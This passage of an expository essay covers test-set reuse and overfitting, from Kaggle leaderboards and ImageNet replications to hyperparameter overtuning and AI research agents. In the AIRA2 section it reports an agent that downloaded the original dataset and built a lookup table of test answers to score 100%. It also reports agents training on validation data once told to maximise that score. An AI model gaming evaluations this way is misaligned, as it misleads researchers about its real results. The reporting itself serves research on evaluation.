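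Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 cases, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The vote did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 random sheets would reach about 61% on a public set of that size.

An honest analyst can easily run into the same problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to them. The simulated analyst set half of the records aside as a holdout set, looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of the strongest into a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier can truly beat 50% on such data. The analyst's mistake was to use the holdout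 records both to check the attributes and to test the classifier.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which the analyst can reach the holdout data only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks about a quantity such as a model's accuracy, the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, with some random variation), the program returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus a little random noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

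When the training and holdout averages agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout data, because the analyst could already compute the training average. When they disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single record. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It works here because an analyst can't fit a model to records whose effect is undetectable. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. On the random data, Thresholdout's accuracy estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

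Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests, where entrants mostly need to know whether they have improved. The organiser chooses a step size η and then does the following for each team:

1. Start with no best score.
2. Compute the error of each new entry on the test set.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best published error by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and record it as the new best.
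4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Errors lie between 0 and 1, so a team can improve by a full step only about 1/η times. Anyone who knows when the improvements happened and what the new scores were can reconstruct everything the team has learned. That record takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits, so it allows far fewer possible models than a full list of k exact scores. A small η makes the published scores more precise but reveals more, and the best compromise gives a maximum error of order

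$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of entries k now matters only through its logarithm. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it is weak for small test sets. With 4,000 test cases and 1,000 entries, the expression comes to about 0.16, before any constant factor.

In practice the Ladder does better than that. Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own step size by checking whether a new entry beats the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference. Against the voting trick, the error in its published score was no larger than one would expect from the best of k random entries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*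 (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that lets entrants overfit severely when the test set is small.

Blum and Hardt then replayed a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 entries from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary scoring, with no statistically significant difference. The ordinary scoring had worked well because the teams had hardly overfitted.

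### New images for old tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked two of the most heavily used test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), by building new ones.

For CIFAR-10, the team took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the originals came from, and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which paid workers had done for the original, and the new test set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it became its selection frequency. The grids also included original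 ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too. The team then drew ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with a range of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals.

Every model did worse on the new images. The table gives a selection, with each model's rank among all those tested on that collection.

| Collection | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
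|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
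| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points across the models on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equated the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places near the top, which means little because their original scores were 0.4 points apart and their new scores were equal.

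### Why the ranking matters

A rise in error from an old test set S to a new one S′ has three parts. If P is the distribution behind the old images and Q the distribution behind the new ones, then

$$L_{S'}(f)-L_S(f) = \underbrace{L_P(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{L_Q(f)-L_P(f)}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{L_{S'}(f)-L_Q(f)}_{\text{sampling luck}}.$$

With 10,000 new images, sampling luck should move a model's score by about one point at most, which is too little to matter much here. Nobody can separate the other two parts for a single model, because nobody knows P. Comparing many models helps, because later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images and so had more opportunity to overfit. If their higher scores came from that tuning, much of their lead should disappear on new images.

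On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew slightly, from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to all the models' results on each dataset. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Adaptive overfitting would likely have pushed these slopes below 1.

A slope above 1 is what one should expect if the new images are simply harder. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every classifier j has a skill s_j and every image has a difficulty. Difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

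$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Raising the average difficulty μ lowers the number in brackets by the same amount for every classifier. Near 100% this costs few points, because Φ is almost flat there, and it costs more for weaker classifiers.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this very well. Lowering the number in brackets by 0.45 reduces an accuracy of 98.4% to 95.5% and one of 88.5% to about 77%, so a single change in difficulty accounts for the falls at both ends of the table. On ImageNet the required change is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. The difference amounts to about 1.5 percentage points of PNASNet's accuracy. Either a wider spread of difficulty in the new images or a little adaptive overfitting could explain it.

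Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures. One used only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original level. The other used the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points above it. On the version with matched frequencies, accuracy had fallen by an average of 11.8 points. Nobody had tuned a model on any of these pictures, so the 14-point range comes entirely from which correctly labelled pictures the team chose, not from adaptive overfitting.

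This shows that a small shift can cause a drop as large as the one observed, but it doesn't identify the actual shift. The matched pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals, so by that measure they should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people labelled the images. They also acknowledge that years of tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Ruling that out requires new test data from exactly the same source as the old.

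### Public and final scores on Kaggle

The organisers of a Kaggle contest divide the test cases into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Teams submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which are which, and during the contest they see only their public scores. The private scores decide the winner. If a team has overfitted to the public cases, its public score should be higher than its private one.

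*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 entries each. In most of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Heavy adaptive overfitting would have pushed the public scores above the private ones.

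An average over all entries could hide overfitting by the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of entries by public score. In two of the four busiest contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely. The public scores were about one point above the private scores in a contest about insurance purchases, and about one point below them in one about speech recognition.

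The researchers found traces of overfitting with a finer test. For each entry, they calculated how often a random division of the test cases would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Unusually large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top entries and least common among the teams' first attempts, as one would expect from adaptive overfitting. However, the calculation treats each entry as if it had its own random division, when all the entries in a contest share one. Also, on a test with nearly 200,000 cases, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

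Five accuracy contests had much larger gaps. In one, about recognising surfaces from robot data, the organisers had not divided the cases properly at random. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, so its roughly 4,000 test cases were far from independent. The other three had only 90 to 209 cases in one part of the test. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to badly divided data and small samples, and suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

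Individual teams can still hurt their results by tuning to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest in which close to 2,000 participants tried to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. The team in first place on the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Its public score had a sharp peak at certain settings that was absent from its private score. The fall in rank alone would be weaker evidence of overfitting, because teams with nearly equal scores can change places by luck.

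Later work on Kaggle is consistent with this. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, finds that entries sometimes overfit the public rankings, so it uses the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over a contest, though both can vary considerably.

Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this because Kaggle restricts how often teams may submit, so the contests show only what happens under such limits.

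### Why the damage was so small

Models make more similar mistakes than the theory assumes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two of them were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 classified the same 27.8% of the images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly. Two models' scores can differ only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If two models have equal true accuracy and agree this way on 85% of 50,000 images, luck typically separates their scores by about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.28 if their mistakes were independent. A researcher who copies a successful design with small changes therefore gets few new chances to score higher by luck.

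Similarity between models also improves the formal guarantees. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, to be tested on ImageNet before the risk that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Mania and colleagues raise that number fourfold using the measured similarity, and to about 100 million with a stronger assumption that real models only roughly satisfy. Choosing each model based on earlier scores can quickly exceed even that limit. If every possible score led to a different next model, there would be 2.5 billion possible third models. The theorem shows how similarity could protect a test set, but it only partly explains the ImageNet record.

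ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also have helped limit overfitting. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a yes-or-no contest, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000 classes. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of scores an attacker needs for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They then tried to overfit ImageNet, using a good classifier to narrow down the likely labels for each image. Their best attack inflated the score by about 3 points after 5,000 entries, while the coin-tossing vote would gain about 7 points from as many entries on a yes-or-no test of the same size. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten, and a Kaggle contest that Roelofs and colleagues studied had just two, dogs and cats.

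How researchers use scores probably matters too. Blum and Hardt point out that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old best are effectively following the Ladder, even if they can see exact scores. Recht and colleagues add that researchers test only a narrow range of models, mostly ones trained by standard methods to fit the same training images well. The voting trick instead uses random answer sheets. Recht and colleagues found little reason to prefer one of these two explanations, and both could be true. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related idea on AI research agents, that successful strategies can be described in a few words.

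### When a better test score carries over

The linear relationship that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports a study of more than 100,000 models under 60 distribution shifts in images and text. Accuracy usually fell sharply on the shifted data, but it was often linearly related to accuracy on the original data, with better models staying ahead. This pattern held across different network designs, training methods and amounts of training data.

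Miller also rebuilt the test set for SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. The results again showed no sign of adaptive overfitting, even after more than five years of heavy reuse. On questions about text from other sources, the models' scores fell by large and similar amounts, and their ranking often stayed the same.

This is fairly good news for someone choosing a model, because the one with the best ordinary score will often be the best, or close to it, after a shift of this kind. But that score is a poor guide to how accurate the model will be after the shift, and efforts to make models more robust have not helped much. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, and it fell almost exactly on the same line as the others. Miller suspects that the sensitivity comes from the benchmark datasets,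 in which case new training methods alone are unlikely to remove it.

Miller found that the relation is weaker for some shifts. One possible reason is that classifiers can differ in which features they use, whereas the model of skill and difficulty gives each classifier a single skill that counts equally before and after the shift. Suppose a genuine sign of illness gives the right answer for 85% of patients everywhere, while a shortcut such as posture is right for 95% of patients in the original data and 50% elsewhere. A classifier that relies on the shortcut for a randomly chosen share w of patients, and on the genuine sign for the rest, has an accuracy of 85 + 10w per cent on the original test and 85 − 35w per cent elsewhere. Among such classifiers, one that scores a point higher on the original test loses 3.5 points elsewhere, so choosing the highest original score means choosing the classifier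 that is least accurate elsewhere.

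## Automated search: hyperparameter tuners and AI research agents

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy". Yann LeCun of Facebook replied angrily in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported both the speech and the reply. Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help, and asked for "simple experiments and simple theorems". The follow-up *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) explains that the speakers had used "alchemy" to mean a method that produces practical results, not as an insult.

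The dispute left open how far to trust a result found by trial and error. Programs now do much of the searching, which makes the question easier to study because a researcher can run the same search many times and check the best result from each run on data the search never used.

### Overfitting the validation score

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. A tuner is a program that tries many combinations of these settings, called configurations. It trains a model with each one, estimates the model's error on held-out data and keeps the configuration with the lowest estimate. When data are scarce, the tuner may use cross-validation, as Google's team did with its flu data. In cross-validation, the tuner splits the data into, say, five parts, holds out each part in turn and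 averages the results.

Tuning fits hyperparameters to the validation data, so it can overfit that data just as training can overfit the training data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) recounts how Cawley and Talbot examined this in 2010. A validation estimate can have bias, meaning that it is too high or too low on average, and variance, meaning that it depends on which cases happened to be in the data. A bias that affects every configuration equally doesn't change their ranking, but variance does, and the tuner then picks whichever configuration scored best by chance. In Cawley and Talbot's simulations, validation performance could keep improving while test performance got worse, though their evidence from real data was more limited. Bertran and colleagues add that the harm could be as large as the difference between one learning algorithm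 and another.

Suppose a default configuration has a true error of 20%, and a tuner tries fifty others that each have a true error of 21%. With 100 validation cases, each measured error varies by about four points, and the lowest of the fifty averages about 12%. The tuner will nearly always select one of the fifty and report a large improvement, although it has made the model worse. With 10,000 cases, the variation falls to 0.4 points, and the tuner selects the default a little more than half the time. These figures assume that the measured errors are independent. Testing every configuration on the same cases makes the comparison somewhat fairer.

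Nested cross-validation gives an honest estimate of what tuning achieves. It puts the whole tuning procedure inside a second round of cross-validation:

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run the tuner on the other four, using its own inner cross-validation, and retrain the winning configuration on all four.
3. Measure the error of that model on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each outer part in turn, and average the five errors.

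The average contains no selection bias, because no outer part was used to choose the model tested on it. It describes the tuning procedure rather than any single configuration, since the five rounds may produce five different ones. It also tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each model is trained on only four-fifths of the data. The main drawback is the extra computation. With 100 configurations and five inner parts, ordinary tuning takes 500 training runs and the nested version takes about 2,500.

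Nested cross-validation measures the damage but doesn't repair it, because the tuner still picks the same configurations.

### How often tuning makes things worse

Schneider and colleagues named the problem overtuning and measured how common it is. At any point in a run, the leader is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Write λ*ₜ for the leader after t tries, and L_P(λ) for the true error of a model trained with configuration λ. Overtuning is the amount by which the present leader is worse than the best leader the tuner has already had:

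$$\text{overtuning}_t = L_P(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s\le t} L_P(\lambda^*_s).$$

Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement any leader made over the starting configuration. If the starting configuration has an error of 20%, the best leader 15% and the final leader 16%, relative overtuning is 0.2, because the run lost a fifth of its gain. If the final leader's error is 21%, relative overtuning is 1.2, and the user would have done better not to tune.

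This definition leaves out the gap between validation error and true error. Schneider and colleagues argue that tuners use validation scores only to rank configurations, so the scores can be far too optimistic and still be useful for ranking.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded validation and test results for every configuration. The tuners had chosen configurations at random or from a fixed grid. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, relative overtuning was above 1, which means tuning ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

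Those shares exclude about 38.5% of all runs, in which no leader improved on the starting configuration by more than 0.001 (on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1), because dividing by so small a gain would make the relative measure meaningless. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all runs, plus however many of the excluded runs also ended below their starting point. Collections also differed widely around the average. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs, and the severe kind in more than 15%.

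One of those two collections was large and systematic enough to show what makes overtuning more or less likely. It had 14,400 tuning runs, each trying 500 configurations, on ten yes-or-no classification datasets with training data cut to 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Training on 5,000 cases instead of 500 lowered the odds of overtuning by about 47%. Replacing a single validation split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation lowered them by about 38%. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for Elastic Net. Longer tuning raised the risk, but with diminishing effect.

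Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, which use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts, and one of them found truly better configurations than random search did. Adaptive overfitting would lead one to expect a worse result, but the benefit of searching in promising places seems to have outweighed the extra chance to fit noise.

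Stopping the search early to limit overfitting had only a small effect, perhaps because it also prevents the tuner from finding better configurations. Choosing the final configuration on a separate set of cases can even hurt performance, as Lévesque found in 2018 with 118 datasets, because those cases are no longer available for tuning.

### Agents that write the training code

A hyperparameter tuner can only change the settings someone has given it, but an AI research agent, which is a language model connected to a computer, can rewrite the whole training program. The agent writes and runs a script that trains a model, reads the validation score and decides what to change. It repeats this loop for hours or days.

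*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's work as a search through a growing collection of scripts. At each step the agent picks an existing script and, for example, improves it, repairs it or combines it with another. A greedy agent always works on the script with the best score. Other agents sometimes return to weaker scripts that might lead to better ones. When time runs out, each agent submits its script with the highest validation score.

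This last step relies on a score the agent measured itself. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes an agent called MLEvolve that submits the solution with the best reported validation result. A language model reads that result from the output of the solution's own program, and nobody checks the ranking at the end. Another agent in the paper chose a blend of two models because it scored 0.944 in cross-validation, while the individual models scored 0.942 and 0.938. On a small dataset, such differences could easily be due to chance.

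Toledo and colleagues tested their agents on 22 past Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) per attempt. The best agent's final entry would have earned a Kaggle medal in 47.7% of attempts. They also ran an earlier greedy agent, AIDE, 20 times on each contest. Its medal rate as judged by its validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

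To measure this effect, they let the search run on validation scores as usual but picked the final entry by its test score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. They then used test scores to guide the entire search. This brought no further gain for the two less greedy methods, so their ordinary searches had already produced good scripts that the agents failed to select. For the greedy agents, picking the final entry by test score closed more than 60% of the gap between the ordinary search and the one guided entirely by test scores.

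No practical method could recover all of those 9 to 13 points, because picking the entry with the highest test score and then awarding medals on that same score rewards luck on the test cases as well as quality. Toledo and colleagues tried a remedy with a milder form of the same weakness. They submitted the three scripts with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test. This gained about 10 points, but some of that gain came from having three chances.

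### Noise in the agents' own scores

Many of the same researchers later questioned whether "overfitting" was the right explanation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a new agent that can't grade its own work. Before the search starts, a program divides the labelled data at random into three fixed sets:

- 80% for training, which the agent can see in full.
- 10% for the search. The agent never sees these labels. A separate program scores each solution on them and returns only the score.
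- 10% for choosing the final entry. Neither the agent nor the search program uses this set until the search is over.

The contest's own test set remains separate from all three. The researchers call this arrangement Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

The researchers ran the agent for 72 hours on 30 Kaggle contests, three times each, and then removed one component at a time. The table gives the agent's average percentile rank, which is the percentage of Kaggle competitors it would have beaten. The standard errors are around four points.

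| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| With one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Without building on earlier solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that hidden evaluation improved results by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the averages in the table differ by slightly more. At 24 hours, removing hidden evaluation lowered performance as much as removing seven of the eight GPUs. The one-GPU version kept improving after that, but the version without hidden evaluation, which scored itself, did not.

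Entries chosen by their search scores kept improving on the test as the run went on. The researchers reasoned that these entries would have got worse if the agent had been overfitting the search set. Choosing the final entry on the untouched 10% also made hardly any difference. The researchers concluded that the earlier decline had come from evaluation noise, not from memorising the data. In the older setup, each solution could split the data in its own way and calculate its score with its own code, so a solution could rank first because of an easy split or a mistake.

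One such mistake occurred in a contest about predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's script stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned an error of exactly zero whatever the model predicted. No real solution could beat that, so a search that relied on this score would keep the script as its best for the rest of the run.

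The timing in the table supports the noise explanation. Overfitting through repeated use of the same data should build up gradually, but the version without hidden evaluation was already 16.5 points behind after three hours. Viakhirev and colleagues' experiment with eight configurations of a language model also supports the noise explanation, because the winner's score was much less inflated when every configuration answered the same questions.

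The word "overfitting" is still defensible, because an agent that picks a script that scored well on an easy split has chosen it for an accident of the data. The experiment makes it unlikely that agents gradually learn the contents of a fixed validation set, which would be a more worrying form of overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that this could still happen when agents have more computing power.

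The experiment also doesn't show which part of hidden evaluation matters most, because the researchers removed the fixed splits, the hidden labels and the independent scoring all at once. Fixed splits may not matter most. Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for each configuration reduced overtuning in one setting, where tuners used a single validation split and scored models by how well they ranked cases. Across all settings, it increased overtuning slightly. However, a tuner uses the same scoring code for every configuration, while an agent writes its own and can get it wrong.

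Hiding the labels doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried their agent on 20 research tasks. It beat the best published result on 11, but when they read the code, they found that only six of those results were clean. In one run on financial questions, the agent had found the original dataset online, downloaded it, and built a table that matched test questions to their answers. It scored 100%, against a published best of 78%. A test set of new questions would have exposed the table, but an untouched sample of the same public questions would not.

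### Strategies that fit in a short message

Kaggle contestants and ImageNet researchers reused their test data heavily with little harm. Bertran and colleagues propose that the harm was small because successful strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a training method and a few settings. Such a list can't contain enough information to capture the peculiarities of thousands of validation cases.

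The argument rests on a simple theorem. Let M be a finite set of possible descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the validation data, and suppose that each description m leads to one model h_m by a process that doesn't use those data. If S is a validation set of n cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these models satisfies

$$\bigl|L_S(h_m)-L_P(h_m)\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(2|M|/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}.$$

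This is the guarantee for models fixed in advance, applied to all |M| possible models. Hoeffding's inequality limits each model's chance of a gap larger than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Setting |M| times that limit equal to δ gives the bound.

The number of times the researcher looked at the validation set does not appear in it. The researcher can run a thousand experiments, each guided by the last, as long as everything learned from the validation data passes through one short message. What counts is how many different messages were possible. If the message has at most B tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary V, that number is at most |V|^(B+1), and the bound becomes

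$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the bound allows a gap of about 6 percentage points with 50,000 validation cases and about 20 points with 5,000. It is loose, partly because it treats every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally likely.

Bertran and colleagues could test the idea directly because a language model, unlike a human researcher, can start afresh. They used copies of Claude Opus in three roles. An explorer worked on a problem for up to several hundred rounds, submitting models and receiving their validation scores. A compressor read the explorer's records and summarised its strategy in a message of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A reproducer, with no memory of the search, had to rebuild the model from only that message, the training data and some starter code.

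The eight datasets covered census records, simulated gene measurements, film reviews, two image-recognition problems, image generation, language modelling and the prediction of human preferences. Each time the explorer set a new best score, the researchers compressed its strategy. With 32 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of the 41 checkpoints, and it did equally well with 64. The three failures were on the image-recognition problems. The explorers' scores on a further holdout set, which no agent saw, stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

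A reproducer matched the explorer if its result was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. This threshold is generous, since it allows a drop from 94% accuracy to about 89%. On the film reviews, the best strategies reached about 94% and reproducers that received a blank message averaged 91.1%, so they would probably have passed too. The simulated gene data were a harder test, because a blank message gave about 62%, compared with about 75% for a good strategy. On those data, 32 tokens were enough to pass at all four checkpoints.

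The clearest evidence comes from a language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual choices. The compressor shortened its description in stages, and five reproducers worked from each version. Their results stayed good with descriptions as short as 16 tokens but got much worse at 8 tokens, which were too few to include several important settings.

These messages can be this short only because their reader already knows the field. One of them, for example, uses "muon.1" to specify a training method and its setting. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity depends on the language of description. This is true here too, but it matters less because the theorem allows any language created without using the validation data. That condition would fail if the language model had been trained on the validation cases. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because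 the explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, but they don't rule it out.

The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. A close match suggests that the explorer's model is sound, but doesn't guarantee it.

### One bit of feedback

In the other experiment, the explorer received only a single bit after each submission, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The original Ladder also publishes a rounded score when a model improves.

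Now the possible descriptions are the possible records of feedback. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the record up to the j-th improvement is settled by which of the later submissions were the other j − 1. With a limit of T submissions, there are at most

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

such records. Bertran and colleagues fixed the limits in advance at 50 submissions and seven improvements, which allows about 14 million records for the seventh. With 5,000 validation cases, the theorem then guarantees at 95% confidence that the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy and the seventh's within 4.7. If the explorer saw exact scores, the same argument would have to allow for up to 5,001⁴⁹ possible records, and the margin would be about 20 points.

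This guarantee covers the explorer's own models. A more precise calculation for accuracy scores narrowed the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points. The margins were narrow enough to show that the best models were truly better than some of the earlier ones.

On all eight datasets, over three runs with each kind of feedback, the explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout data as those with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between strategies with large effects, so knowing which one did better is enough.

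This is close to the combination of simple experiment and simple theorem that Rahimi had asked for. It is also consistent with the overtuning results, even though the outcomes differed. Tuning did the most harm with 500 cases and a single split, which leaves about 100 cases for validation, while Bertran's explorers had at least 5,000 validation cases in every dataset.

### When agents can see the validation data

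If short messages can't carry the details of a validation set, gains that depend on those details should disappear when a reproducer starts again from a short message. To check this, Bertran and colleagues tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy above all else and gave them the validation cases with their labels. They also shrank the validation sets for five of the datasets, in one image problem from 5,000 pictures to 200, and added wrong labels to two of those five.

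The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. At all 38, the reproducers fell short of the explorer's validation result by more than 5%, even though they had 128 tokens to work from, compared with 64 or 32 in the main test. They also fell short at 6 of the 64 other checkpoints. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good warning sign of overfitting, with some false alarms.

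Training on the validation data is blatant overfitting, and an engineer could detect it by reading the code. The experiment doesn't show that short messages would expose a milder case, such as a strategy that gained two points through hundreds of small adjustments. A reproducer could score two points lower than that strategy and still count as a match.

None of these experiments tests distribution shift. Bertran and colleagues made the validation and holdout sets by randomly dividing one pool of cases for six of the eight datasets, and took both sets from a single source for the other two. AIRA2's three sets also came from a random division of each contest's training data. Good agreement between such sets shows that a model will work on more cases of the same kind.

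A short description of a strategy doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut either. The Covid models that recognised posture could have come from a strategy described in very few words, because the coincidence was in the training images, not the strategy. A reproducer using the same images would end up with a model that recognised posture again, and would match the explorer's score. *FML-bench* (2026) includes tasks that could reveal this kind of failure. In one, an agent has to improve a classifier of coloured handwritten digits, and the final score comes from an unseen domain where a misleading correlation from the training data no longer holds.

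## Chatbot rankings and coding benchmarks

Companies usually publish a language model's test scores when they release it, and journalists, customers and rivals read them as a measure of progress. This gives companies a reason to seek a high score as well as a good model. These scores can mislead for three reasons, which people often confuse. The company may have tested many versions and published only the best result. The training data may have included the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination. Or the test may mark correct answers wrong, which makes the score too low.

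### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. University researchers launched it in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating R. On the Arena's scale, the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

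$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

A program computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Models with equal ratings should each win half the time, while a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time and one with a 400-point lead 91%. Two models that have never been matched directly can still be compared through shared opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time.

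Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. For a model that meets equally strong opponents, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

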